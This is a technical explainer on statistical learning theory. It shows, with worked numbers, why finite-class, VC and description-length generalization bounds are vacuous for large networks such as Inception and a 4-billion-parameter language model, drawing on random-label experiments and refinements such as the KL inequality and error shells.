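The size of the smallest such net is called the *covering number*. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses it to derive bounds for deep networks. A net can also cover the functions a network computes rather than its weights, so that one member represents many weight settings with nearly the same output. A plain grid over the weights avoids counting needless precision, but the logarithm of its size is still proportional to the number of weights. At 5.3 nats per weight, a network with a million weights would need about 2.7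 million examples before the margin fell below 100 points.

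## The bound set against measured test accuracy

For one well-known image classifier, the finite-class bound allows an error rate of about 1,900%, while the network mislabels 14% of new images. Much of this excess comes from counting every stored bit, so counting the class more carefully would reduce it. But the same network can fit random labels perfectly, which rules out any useful bound that depends only on the class, the number of examples and δ.

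### An image classifier with 1.6 million weights

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The images fall into ten equally common classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, so random guessing gives an error rate of 90%. One of the networks was a small version of Inception, a design that applies many small filters across an image. It had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image.

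The network correctly labelled all the training images and 85.75% of the test images, so its measured generalization gap was 14.25 percentage points. The researchers trained it without explicit regularization, meaning deliberate measures to keep it from memorizing the data, such as a penalty on large weights.

At 32 bits per weight, the weights take up about 52.8 million bits, so ln|H| is about 36.6 million nats. The ln(1/δ) term adds only 3 nats at δ = 0.05. Dividing the total by 2n, or 100,000, gives 366, and the square root of that is 19.1. Since the training error is zero, the bound on the true error is 1,910%. The test images alone give an upper bound of 15.5%, with 95% confidence.

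Storing the weights less precisely does not help enough. Even with a single bit per weight, the margin is 3.4, or 340 points.

The zero-error bound also applies, because the network makes no training mistakes, but it gives a larger number, about 730. It divides ln|H| by n without taking a square root, so it is tighter than the general bound only when ln|H| is below n/2, which is 25,000 nats here. The number is so large partly because the derivation replaces (1 − ε)^n with e^(−nε), which is accurate only for small ε. Without that step, the bound is 1 − e^(−732), less than 10^(−317) below 100%.

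To bring the general margin down to the measured gap of 14.25 points, the researchers would have needed about 900 million training images, 18,000 times as many as they had. With their 50,000 images, they would have needed a class small enough that about 370 bytes could identify any member, whereas the network's weights take up 6.6 million bytes.

The margin is also a poor way to rank networks. The table compares four networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without explicit regularization. The margins are calculated at 32 bits per weight. Two of the networks are fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

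| Network | Weights | Finite-class margin | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 1,913 points | 14.3 points |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 1,755 points | 23.9 points |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 1,962 points | 47.6 points |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 1,638 points | 49.5 points |

The network with the smallest margin has the largest gap, and Inception has the smallest gap despite its second-largest margin. Someone who chose among these designs by their bounds would pick the one that did worst on the test images. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes a similar mismatch as networks grow. Adding parameters raises the standard measures of class size, but error on new data tends to fall or stay level.

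### A language model with 4 billion weights

The numbers are larger still for recent language models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on 456,285 maths questions. The model earned a reward whenever a program confirmed its final answer.

If such training updates every weight and stores each one in 16 bits, ln|H| is about 44 billion nats and the margin is about 220, or 22,000 percentage points. Compared with the Inception example, the model has about 2,400 times as many weights but only nine times as many training examples. Bringing the margin below 100 points would take about 22 billion questions.

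Zhu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. Even LoRA's smallest standard setting gave vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model at every precision they tried, and they obtained useful bounds only by compressing the update much further.

### Training on random labels

Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same predictions, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a better count of the class could not bring the margin close to the measured gap.

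In "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2017), Zhang et al. replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten classes, picked at random, and kept these labels fixed throughout training. They left the images, the network and the training settings unchanged. Inception reached 100% training accuracy, as it had with the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The researchers had expected training to fail or slow down substantially, because the new labels had nothing to do with the images. Test accuracy was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

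The other three networks also fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, Inception still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily as they randomized more. It also fitted the training set when they replaced the photographs with random noise.

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on these images, without any tuning of its training settings for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

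AlexNet failed to fit random labels when trained with a penalty on large weights, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fit them with such a penalty. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment with three kinds of network. One of them, an LSTM, did not fit the random labels perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorize any labels for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to turn each input into a different number. As this number rises, n hidden units switch on one after another, so each new unit can correct the output for the next input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, and Inception has 16 times as many.

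### Why a better count cannot close the gap

Suppose someone proposes a new margin M for Inception. M may measure the class in any way, but it can depend only on the class, n and δ, and it must hold for every distribution.

In one such distribution, images are drawn as before and each label is the roll of a fair ten-sided die. The roll is independent of the image, so every network in the class has a true error of exactly 90%. The randomly labelled training set is a sample from this distribution, and training produced a network in the class that makes no mistakes on it. That network has a generalization gap of 90 percentage points, so M has to be at least 0.9 to cover it.

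The bound may fail on a small share of samples, and this sample could have been one of them. But replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most 1/50,000, so by McDiarmid's inequality the largest gap is nearly the same for almost every sample. One perfect fit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that M is at least about 0.89.

Restoring the true labels does not change the class, n or δ, so M stays the same. Any such bound must therefore allow an error rate of about 90%, no better than guessing, for a network whose test error is 14.25%.

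The finite-class bound itself does slightly worse. Each network gives one set of labels to the 50,000 images, and there are 10^50,000 possible sets, so a class that can fit nearly all of them must have about that many members. This makes ln|H| about 115,000 nats and the margin 107 points. If the class can fit only one set in a million, ln|H| falls by 14 nats. Better counting could reduce the margin from 1,910 points to about 107, but no further. For a class of this size, the zero-error bound without its simplification gives 90%, the same error rate as guessing.

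Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training can reach only a small part of the class. Some researchers had hoped this was true, which would make the class that matters much smaller than the full one. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, reported in 1994 that Vapnik had conjectured it about backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. But if training could reach only a small class, it would have made many mistakes on the random training labels. It fitted them, so the reachable networks include ones that memorize noise.

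The argument also applies to measures of the training procedure that ignore the labels. One example is uniform stability, the most that replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that it has the same value for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

A bound can avoid this argument if it depends on the labels or on the particular network that training returns. Restricting the bound to the distribution of real photographs and true labels is less promising. Golikov (2020) points out in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* that a network can fit the true training labels together with random labels on additional images. Such a network has zero training error but generalizes poorly, and a bound for the whole class must cover it too.

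### How much language models can memorize

More recently, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences to measure how much data they could store (*How much do language models memorize?*). They measured how many bits the trained model saved in describing its training data, and made the data set larger until this number stopped rising. The models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little.

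A model cannot hold more information about its data than the number of bits needed to identify it within H, so log₂|H| must be at least the number of bits of information it holds. If Qwen3.5-4B can store 3.5 bits of information per parameter, counting distinct models instead of the bits used to store the parameters could reduce its margin from 220 to no lower than about 103.

Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small models trained on random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appears 100 times. The amount stored evidently depends on the data and the training, so these figures are not precise limits. But even 0.78 bits per parameter would give the 4-billion-parameter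 model a margin of about 49, or 4,900 percentage points.

### Earlier comparisons with learning curves

Researchers noticed the discrepancy long before networks had millions of weights. They usually tested bounds based on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension plays a role similar to log₂|H| but also works for infinite classes. When the learner makes no training mistakes, these bounds fall roughly in proportion to 1/n.

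Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, compared such bounds with *learning curves*, which show how the error on new examples falls as the training set grows. In one task, a network had to decide whether more than half of its 50 binary inputs were 1. In another, the inputs could be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the network had to decide whether their sum exceeded 25. They trained 20 networks at each of many training-set sizes from 40 to 500 and tested each one on 2,048 new examples. They also ran a harder version of each task, using networks with a hidden layer.

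All the measured errors were below the bounds, but the size of the gap depended on the inputs. With inputs of 0 or 1, the error fell exponentially with the number of examples, n, much faster than the bounds did. With real-valued inputs, it fell roughly as 1/n and stayed within a constant factor of one of the bounds. The bounds could not predict this difference because the two kinds of task had the same VC dimension. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992), the longer account, reports the same mixed results.

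*On the Practical Applicability of VC Dimension Bounds* (Holden and Niranjan, 1995) tested predictions of how many examples a classifier needs to recognize vowels from their sound frequencies. Theories that took the training algorithm into account did much better than earlier ones but still had significant shortcomings.

Haussler and colleagues examined the finite-class bound using a simple classifier with N weights, each either +1 or −1, which gives a class of 2^N members. They assumed that one member labels every example correctly and that inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. For large N, they showed that about 1.45N examples are almost always enough to rule out every wrong member. For N = 10,000, that is 14,500 examples. The zero-error bound requires about 1.1 million to guarantee the same result, about 75 times as many, even though the class is finite and the learner makes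 no mistakes on the training examples.

They also noted that networks for recognizing handwritten characters sometimes generalized well with far fewer examples than weights. Since the VC dimension of these networks was presumably close to the number of weights, the VC bounds were vacuous.

### Generalization without a guarantee

A small class is sufficient but not necessary for a small gap. Inception's class is equally large whether the network is trained on true or random labels, but the network generalizes well only with true labels. According to Zhao, the random-label result shows that bounds based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalize.

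Some networks provably generalize even though their VC bounds are vacuous. Kowalczyk and Ferra, in *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate*, studied large multilayer networks with inputs concentrated near a curve. They calculated the worst true error among networks that fit the training data perfectly. When the correct label is always the same and there are ten training examples for each connection to the first hidden layer, this error is about 20%. The VC bound for the same networks is 100%, and it remains 100% for any number of examples per connection, as long as the first hidden layer keeps growing.

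How fast a learner improves can also depend on which rule is correct. Haussler and colleagues considered rules that answer "yes" when every feature on a chosen list is present. With 1,000 possible features, there are about 2^1,000 such rules. Suppose each feature is present in a random half of the examples and the correct answer is always "yes". Each example then rules out about half of the remaining features, so a learner needs only about ten examples to find the correct rule. The zero-error bound gives a figure of about 1,400. If the correct answer is always "no", the error falls only gradually. The class is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only |H|, n and δ can predict both learning curves.

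## Slack in the proof: variance, overlapping errors and duplicate models

The proof of the finite-class bound replaces several exact quantities with larger ones that are easier to calculate. Sharper versions of these steps can make the margin much smaller for small classes. For Inception, which has 1.6 million weights, they lower the bound from about 1,900% to 90% at best, which is no better than guessing.

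### Assuming the largest possible variance

Hoeffding's inequality treats each 0–1 score as if it had the variance of a fair coin toss, 1/4, whatever the true error. At a true error of 1%, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, so the measured error typically differs from the true error by only a fifth as much as it would with a variance of 1/4.

Suppose a network fixed in advance gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong. Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error at no more than 2.2%, with 95% confidence. To get a better limit, we can skip the step that bounds ψ″ by 1/4 and find the best λ for the exact function ψ. The squared distance in Hoeffding's inequality then becomes the *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

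kl(p̂‖p) = p̂·ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂)·ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

The divergence kl(p̂‖p) measures how poorly a measured error p̂ fits a true error p, and is zero when the two are equal. Seldin shows that the chance of measuring exactly p̂ on n examples is e^(−n·kl(p̂‖p)), to within a factor of n + 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error p is either no higher than p̂ or satisfies

kl(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

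The upper limit is the largest p that meets this condition, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval. For 100 mistakes on 10,000 images, the limit is 1.26%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 1.18%, so Markov's inequality, which the proof still uses, raises the limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The KL limit is never looser than Hoeffding's, because kl(p̂‖p) is always at least 2(p − p̂)². When the measured error is 50%, the two limits are practically equal. For small errors, a slightly looser formula makes the improvement easier to see:

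p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n.

This gives 1.30% for the 100 mistakes. As p̂ approaches zero, the square-root term does too, leaving a margin proportional to 1/n.

For a class of hypotheses, ln(|H|/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The KL form also removes the jump between the zero-error bound and the general bound. With a million hypotheses and one mistake on 10,000 examples, the KL form bounds the true error at 0.21%, compared with 2.9% for the general bound.

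*Bernstein's inequality* takes a different route and uses the variance directly. If ν is an upper limit on the variance of scores between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(2ν·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

With ν = 1/4, the first term equals Hoeffding's margin. The variance is usually unknown, so the *empirical* Bernstein inequality uses an estimate from the sample and has larger constants. The table gives the resulting limits for a training error of 1% on 10,000 examples, at δ = 0.05.

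| Inequality | One hypothesis | A class of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.22% | 3.90% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.36% | 2.00% |
| KL | 1.26% | 1.69% |

Bernstein-type bounds are more useful for losses that can take values strictly between 0 and 1. Seldin's extreme example is a loss that always equals 1/2. Its average never varies, but the KL inequality still gives it the same margin of error as a fair coin toss.

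For Inception, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the KL inequality makes little difference. Hoeffding's inequality can guarantee the network's test error of 14.25% only if the class is small enough to give each model a distinct name of about 370 bytes. The KL inequality raises that limit to about 1,390 bytes, but the network's weights take up 6.6 million bytes.

### Rules that fail on the same samples

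The union bound is nearly exact if the hypotheses fail independently. If each of 1,000 hypotheses has a 0.005% chance of looking much too good, the bound is 5%, and the actual chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The bound is far too high when the same unlucky samples make many hypotheses look too good at once, as happens with similar models submitted to a competition.

A threshold rule classifies an example by a single number x, such as the length of an email. The rule with threshold t gives the label 1 if x is at most t and 0 otherwise. If t is a 32-bit number, there are 2^32 rules, or about 4.3 billion. If the correct label is always 0, each rule errs exactly when x is at most t. Its true error is then the probability that x is at most t, and its training error is the fraction of training examples with x at most t.

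With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two-sided union bound gives a margin of 3.6 percentage points for the whole class. But neighbouring thresholds hardly ever disagree. If all 2^32 values of x are equally likely, the chance that any of the 10,000 examples separates two given neighbours is about 2 in a million. Nearly every sample that gives a misleading error estimate for one neighbour therefore gives the same estimate for the other.

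The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* gives a sharper bound for this case. As t varies, the true errors trace out the cumulative distribution of x, and the training errors trace out the same curve as estimated from the sample. In the form of the inequality that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, the probability that the largest vertical distance between the two curves exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the distribution of x.

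This is the same as the two-sided Hoeffding bound for one rule, so the 1.36-point margin for a single threshold holds for all 4.3 billion at once. With 64-bit thresholds, the margin from the union bound rises to 4.9 points, and with real-valued thresholds it is infinite, but the sharper inequality still gives 1.36 points in both cases.

### Counting labelings instead of hypotheses

Few classes have such a convenient inequality, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed a general method based on the *growth function* G(n), the largest number of distinct labelings that a class can produce on any n inputs. For thresholds on a line, G(n) = n + 1, because the labeling depends only on how many of the inputs lie at or below t. On 10,000 different inputs, the thresholds can therefore produce only 10,001 distinct labelings.

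The proof cannot simply put G(n) in place of |H|, because two rules that agree on the training inputs may have different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore imagined a second sample of the same size. If a rule's training error is far from its true error, its errors on the two samples will probably also be far apart. This comparison involves only 2n inputs, so all rules that label those inputs identically count as one. The union bound then needs only G(2n) terms. One version of the resulting margin is

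√((ln G(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n).

For the thresholds, G(2n) is 20,001, and the margin is 3.8 points. This is slightly wider than the 3.6 points from counting all 4.3 billion rules, because the second sample introduces larger constants. But the 3.8-point margin holds at any precision, even for infinitely many thresholds.

The VC dimension d is the largest n for which the growth function G(n) equals 2^n. For the thresholds, d is 1, because a single input can get either label but no threshold gives 0 to the smaller of two inputs and 1 to the larger. By Sauer's lemma, G(n) is at most (en/d)^d when n exceeds d, so its logarithm grows at most logarithmically in n.

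Counting bits can give a tighter bound than counting labelings. *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* (Langford and McAllester, 2004) compares the two methods for a class with ten parameters and a VC dimension of 10, using 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1. For a hypothesis with no training mistakes, the paper's VC formula limits the true error to 24%. The KL bound, which counts bits, limits it to 20% with 32-bit parameters, 11% with 16-bit parameters and 6% with 8-bit parameters. The 32-bit count loses its advantage once the training error exceeds about 2%. At a training error of 10%, it gives a limit of 40%, while the VC formula gives 34%.

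For large networks, counting labelings removes much of the excess, but not enough to make the bound informative. Golikov notes that the VC dimension d of neural networks grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. If d is at least 2n, then G(2n) is 2^(2n), and the margin above is at least 118 points for every n.

### Different weights, same function

Many settings of a network's weights give the same output for every input. In a fully connected network, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. The finite-class bound counts the two settings as different hypotheses, although they always have the same training error and the same test error.

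One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained has 2,352 inputs (three colour values for each of 28 × 28 pixels), three hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs. A layer with *a* inputs and *b* units has *ab* + *b* parameters (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*), so the network has 1,735,178 parameters in total. If each is stored in 32 bits, ln|H| is about 38.5 million nats.

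The units in each of the three hidden layers can be arranged in 512! orders without changing the function the network computes, so each function appears in up to (512!)³ versions, or about 10^3,500. *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning* (2024) notes that such numbers exceed the number of atoms in the universe, and that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have the same redundancy. But the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so counting all the orderings as one removes only 3·ln(512!), or about 8,060 nats, which is 0.02% of the total. This lowers the 1,962-point margin by about 0.2 points.

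Rescaling is another source of duplicates. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. This makes at most one 32-bit number per hidden unit redundant. For 1,536 hidden units, that is about 34,000 nats, or 0.09% of the total.

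Wider networks have more orderings, but the number of weights grows faster. With 5,120 units in each hidden layer instead of 512, reordering would account for only 0.008% of ln|H|. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, examine this argument in general, following a 1988 paper by John Denker and Ben Wittner. They define the information content of the solutions as ln N − ln K, where N is the number of possible weight settings and K is the number that fit the training data. If one setting fits, so do its reorderings, which gives a minimum for K. But as the width w increases, the logarithm of that minimum grows roughly as w·ln w, while ln N grows as w². They conclude that reordering does not explain why very wide networks generalize, although other symmetries that are harder to count might contribute.

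### Hypotheses too poor to fit the data

The proof of the zero-error bound also treats every hypothesis with true error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. A hypothesis with true error e > ε fits all n examples with probability (1 − e)^n, but the proof uses the larger value (1 − ε)^n.

Suppose that 990 of the administrator's 1,000 spam rules have a true error of 50%, and the other ten have lower true errors. She wants 95% confidence that any rule with no training mistakes has a true error of at most 10%. If she knows only that there are 1,000 rules, she needs 94 training emails. But a rule with a 50% error is almost certain to make a mistake long before the 94th email. If she knew how the errors were distributed, she could ignore the 990 poor rules and would need only 51 emails for the other ten.

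Haussler and colleagues built a theory of learning curves on this idea. They sort the hypotheses into *error shells*, each containing the hypotheses with a particular true error. If the shell with error e_j contains Q_j hypotheses, the chance that any hypothesis with a true error of at least ε fits all n examples is at most

Σ Q_j·(1 − e_j)^n,

where the sum covers the shells with e_j ≥ ε. Each shell sets a large number of hypotheses against a small chance of survival, and the limit on the error depends on the worst shell where the numbers still win. Borrowing terms from physics, they describe this as a competition between entropy (the logarithm of Q_j) and energy (which rises with e_j).

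This explains why their classifier with N weights of +1 or −1 needs only about 1.45N examples. A member that differs from the correct one in j weights has a true error of (1/π)·arccos(1 − 2j/N). When N = 10,000, the 10,000 nearest members differ in one weight and have an error of 0.64%. The zero-error bound requires 1.1 million examples because it treats all 2^10,000 members as being as hard to rule out as these. About 1,900 examples are enough to rule out the nearest members because there are so few of them. Members with errors near 25% take the most examples to rule out. There are about e^4,165 of them, and each fits n examples with probability 0.75^n, so ruling them all out takes about 14,500 examples.

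The limit on the error therefore falls slowly to about 25% and then drops suddenly to zero, which physicists call a *phase transition*. A bound of the form ln|H|/n falls smoothly, so it cannot show this drop. In calculations from statistical physics, the actual drop comes at about 1.245N examples for a learner that picks at random among the members that fit, so the shell limit is fairly close. Haussler and colleagues also studied a class that excludes the correct rule, where the sudden drop appears only if the best member has an error below about 1.2%.

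The method requires the true errors, which a learner does not know. Haussler and colleagues calculated the shells from a known distribution of inputs and a known correct rule. Langford and McAllester needed neither, because they used the training errors of all the hypotheses instead.

One way to tighten the bound is to count, for each possible true error q, the hypotheses whose training errors lie within a certain distance of q. With high probability, at most twice this many hypotheses have true errors close to q. The logarithm of the doubled count then replaces ln|H| in the KL bound, with a slightly larger allowance for δ. The largest q compatible with the chosen hypothesis's training error is the upper limit on its true error.

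Suppose a class has 2^300 hypotheses and the learner has 1,000 examples. One hypothesis gets every example right, and all the others get exactly half of them wrong. At δ = 0.05, the ordinary KL bound limits the true error of the first hypothesis to 19%. The method of Langford and McAllester lowers this limit to 1.2%. When the true error q is small, the method counts only the hypothesis that made no mistakes. The others enter the count only when q is at least 40%, and even among 2^300 hypotheses with a true error of 40%, there is almost no chance that any would get all 1,000 examples right.

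Real classes gain less because training errors are more spread out than true errors, so some poor hypotheses look better than they are and raise the count at low values of q. Langford and McAllester argue that this loss can persist at any sample size if the class grows with the sample. They also prove that, for large samples, the version of their bound that uses known true errors is as tight as any bound based only on the chosen hypothesis's training error and the distribution of true errors.

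Computing the histogram is the larger obstacle, since nobody can evaluate every member of a huge class. Langford and McAllester suggest estimating it by random sampling. For small decision trees, it can be calculated exactly. A tree with a fixed structure divides the inputs into groups and assigns one label to each group, so a program can count how many trees have each training error without listing them.

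### What the repairs leave for a large network

Even if we knew every true error, the shell sum would not be useful for the fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters. Suppose the 5,120 weights into its output layer are all zero, and the ten remaining output parameters give "cat" the highest score. The network then predicts "cat" for every image, whatever the values of its other 1,730,048 parameters. Those parameters have roughly e^38,400,000 possible settings, and each gives a network with a true error of 90%.

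Each of these settings fits all 50,000 training images only if every image shows a cat, which has a probability of 10^(−50,000), or about e^(−115,000). The shell sum adds this probability once for each setting, so the total is enormous. But all these settings compute the same function and therefore fit exactly the same training sets, so the probability that at least one of them fits is still 10^(−50,000). Sorting hypotheses by error cannot help here without first merging the duplicates.

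Merging duplicate models can help only up to a point. Inception can fit random labels, so even a perfect count of its distinct functions gives a margin of about 107 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, or a 90% limit on test error from the KL inequality. Almost all of the improvement from 1,910% comes from counting functions instead of weight settings, and very little of it comes from merging settings that differ only in the order or scaling of units.

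The choice of inequality matters once the class is small compared with the data. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 50,000 images and belongs to a class whose members each have a 1,000-byte name. Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to 23.6%, and the KL inequality to 10.5%.

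## Replacing class size with description length

The finite-class bound gives every hypothesis the same margin because it divides the accepted risk of failure, δ, into equal shares. If hypotheses with shorter descriptions get larger shares instead, their margins can be much smaller than those of other hypotheses. Description length is measured in bits, using a code fixed before anyone sees the data. Even a network with millions of weights can therefore get a useful bound if it compresses to a small enough file.

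### Unequal shares of the risk

The administrator may expect a spam rule based on "prize" to work better than one based on "Tuesday". She can give each rule h a weight P(h) and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h) instead of δ/1,000. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to at most 1.

The proof hardly changes. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality with failure probability δ·P(h) gives a margin of √(ln(1/(δ·P(h)))/(2n)). By the union bound, the chance that any rule exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of all the δ·P(h), which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis therefore satisfies

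true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is the *weighted bound*, also called the Occam bound. If every weight is 1/|H|, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H| and the finite-class bound returns.

The class can now be an infinite list. Suppose the administrator lists every possible word, shorter words first, and gives the rule in position i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1. With 200 emails and δ = 0.05, the first rule has a margin of 9.6 percentage points and the thousandth has a margin of 20.5. Each rule on her original list of 1,000 equally weighted rules had a margin of 15.7 points.

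Seldin applies the same idea to decision trees of unlimited depth. A tree of depth d sorts inputs into 2^d groups and gives each group one of two labels, so there are 2^(2^d) trees of that depth. Seldin gives depth d a total weight of 2^(−(d+1)) and divides it equally among those trees. A tree of depth 3 then has a description length of 12 bits, and one of depth 10 has a description length of 1,035 bits. With 10,000 examples, their margins are 2.4 and 19.0 points. The learner doesn't have to choose a maximum depth in advance, but a deeper tree has to fit the data better to get an equally good bound.

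### From weights to file sizes

One way to choose the weights is to write each hypothesis as a string of bits. In a *prefix code*, no string is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. Telephone numbers form a prefix code, so if 112 is a complete number, no other number can start with 112.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and records the results as 0s and 1s. The record begins with a given string of L bits with probability 2^(−L). It can begin with at most one string from a prefix code, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. This is *Kraft's inequality*, and it is exactly the condition that the weights have to meet. If L(h) is the length of the string for h, we can therefore set P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), which gives

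true error ≤ training error + √((0.693·L(h) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Ordinary computer files do not form a prefix code, because the computer records their lengths separately. There are 2^L possible files of L bits, so weights of 2^(−L) would add up to 1 for each length and to infinity over all lengths. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) solves this by adding 2·log₂L + 1 bits to the length of each description. For a file of 1 kB, or 8,000 bits, this adds only 27 bits. If all the files have the same length, known in advance, no extra bits are needed. An uncompressed network with d weights of b bits each then has a description length of bd bits, the same number we got by counting the whole class.

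The zero-error bound also has a weighted version, in which a hypothesis with no training mistakes has a true error of at most (0.693·L(h) + ln(1/δ))/n. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) applies it to a learner that returns the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data. Because the correct rule also fits the data, the learner's choice is never longer than that rule. If the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and there are 50,000 examples, the learner's true error is at most 1.4%, with 95% confidence.

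### The shortest possible description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in a fixed programming language. No algorithm can compute it in general. But a compressed file of the hypothesis, together with its decompression program, is a program that produces the hypothesis, so their combined length is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that the software for loading and running a network does not depend on the training data. The fixed language can therefore include that software from the start, so only the trained network's file counts toward the length.

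The description length depends on the choice of language, but the difference between two languages is at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. Wilson estimates that this program would take kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to datasets of terabytes. However, a few kilobytes can matter a great deal, because the margin depends on the number of examples, not on how many bytes they fill. With 50,000 examples, 5 kB alone gives a margin of 53 points.

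A proof can even describe hypotheses in a language that the learner does not know. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* measures the length of the shortest description of the learner's hypothesis given the correct rule. This works because the correct rule does not depend on the sample. A long hypothesis that differs from the correct rule in one small detail then has a short description. The learner doesn't know the correct rule, so it can't calculate this length, but using the length in the proof can lower the number of examples that the theory requires.

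### One kilobyte against one megabyte

Suppose one setting of the small Inception network's weights compresses to 1 kB and another needs 1 MB. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound gives both a margin of 1,913 points. The weighted bound gives 23.6 points for the first and 745 for the second.

The table shows how the margin depends on the compressed size. The last column uses the KL inequality.

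| Compressed size | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Limit on true error with no training mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 7.6 points | 1.1% |
| 1 kB | 23.6 points | 10.5% |
| 10 kB | 74.5 points | 67.0% |
| 1 MB | 745 points | 100% |

Files this small are possible for simple tasks. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed a network that recognizes handwritten digits to 0.38 kB in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*.

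The training error in the bound must be measured on the network that the compressed file produces. If compression rounds the weights and the rounded network makes more mistakes, those mistakes count. Anyone who tries several compression methods and keeps the best result must also add enough bits to the description length to identify the method used, such as three bits for eight methods.

### Why the weights have to come before the data

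Hoeffding's inequality requires a failure probability that does not depend on the sample, so the proof fails if someone adjusts the weights after seeing the data. The best of the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers discussed earlier typically gets 551 of 1,000 examples right. With equal weights, its margin is 7.0 points, more than the 5.1 points it gained by luck. If someone gave it a weight of 1/2 after the test, its margin would shrink to 4.3 points. The bound would then put its true error at no more than 49.2%, when it is 50%.

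Poor weights chosen in advance do much less damage. If the eventual winner had a weight of only one in a million, its margin would be 9.2 points, which is looser but still valid. The weights are called a *prior*, a term from Bayesian statistics, but they do not have to express anyone's beliefs. Wilson stresses that the training procedure does not have to use them either. If training favours complicated networks while the prior favours simple ones, the bound still holds but is loose.

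No prior can favour every hypothesis, since at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, and the theory doesn't tell us which ones to favour. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example using the numbers 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. An unknown function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit, but they disagree at 0. The first belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀ and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each of which has 361 members.

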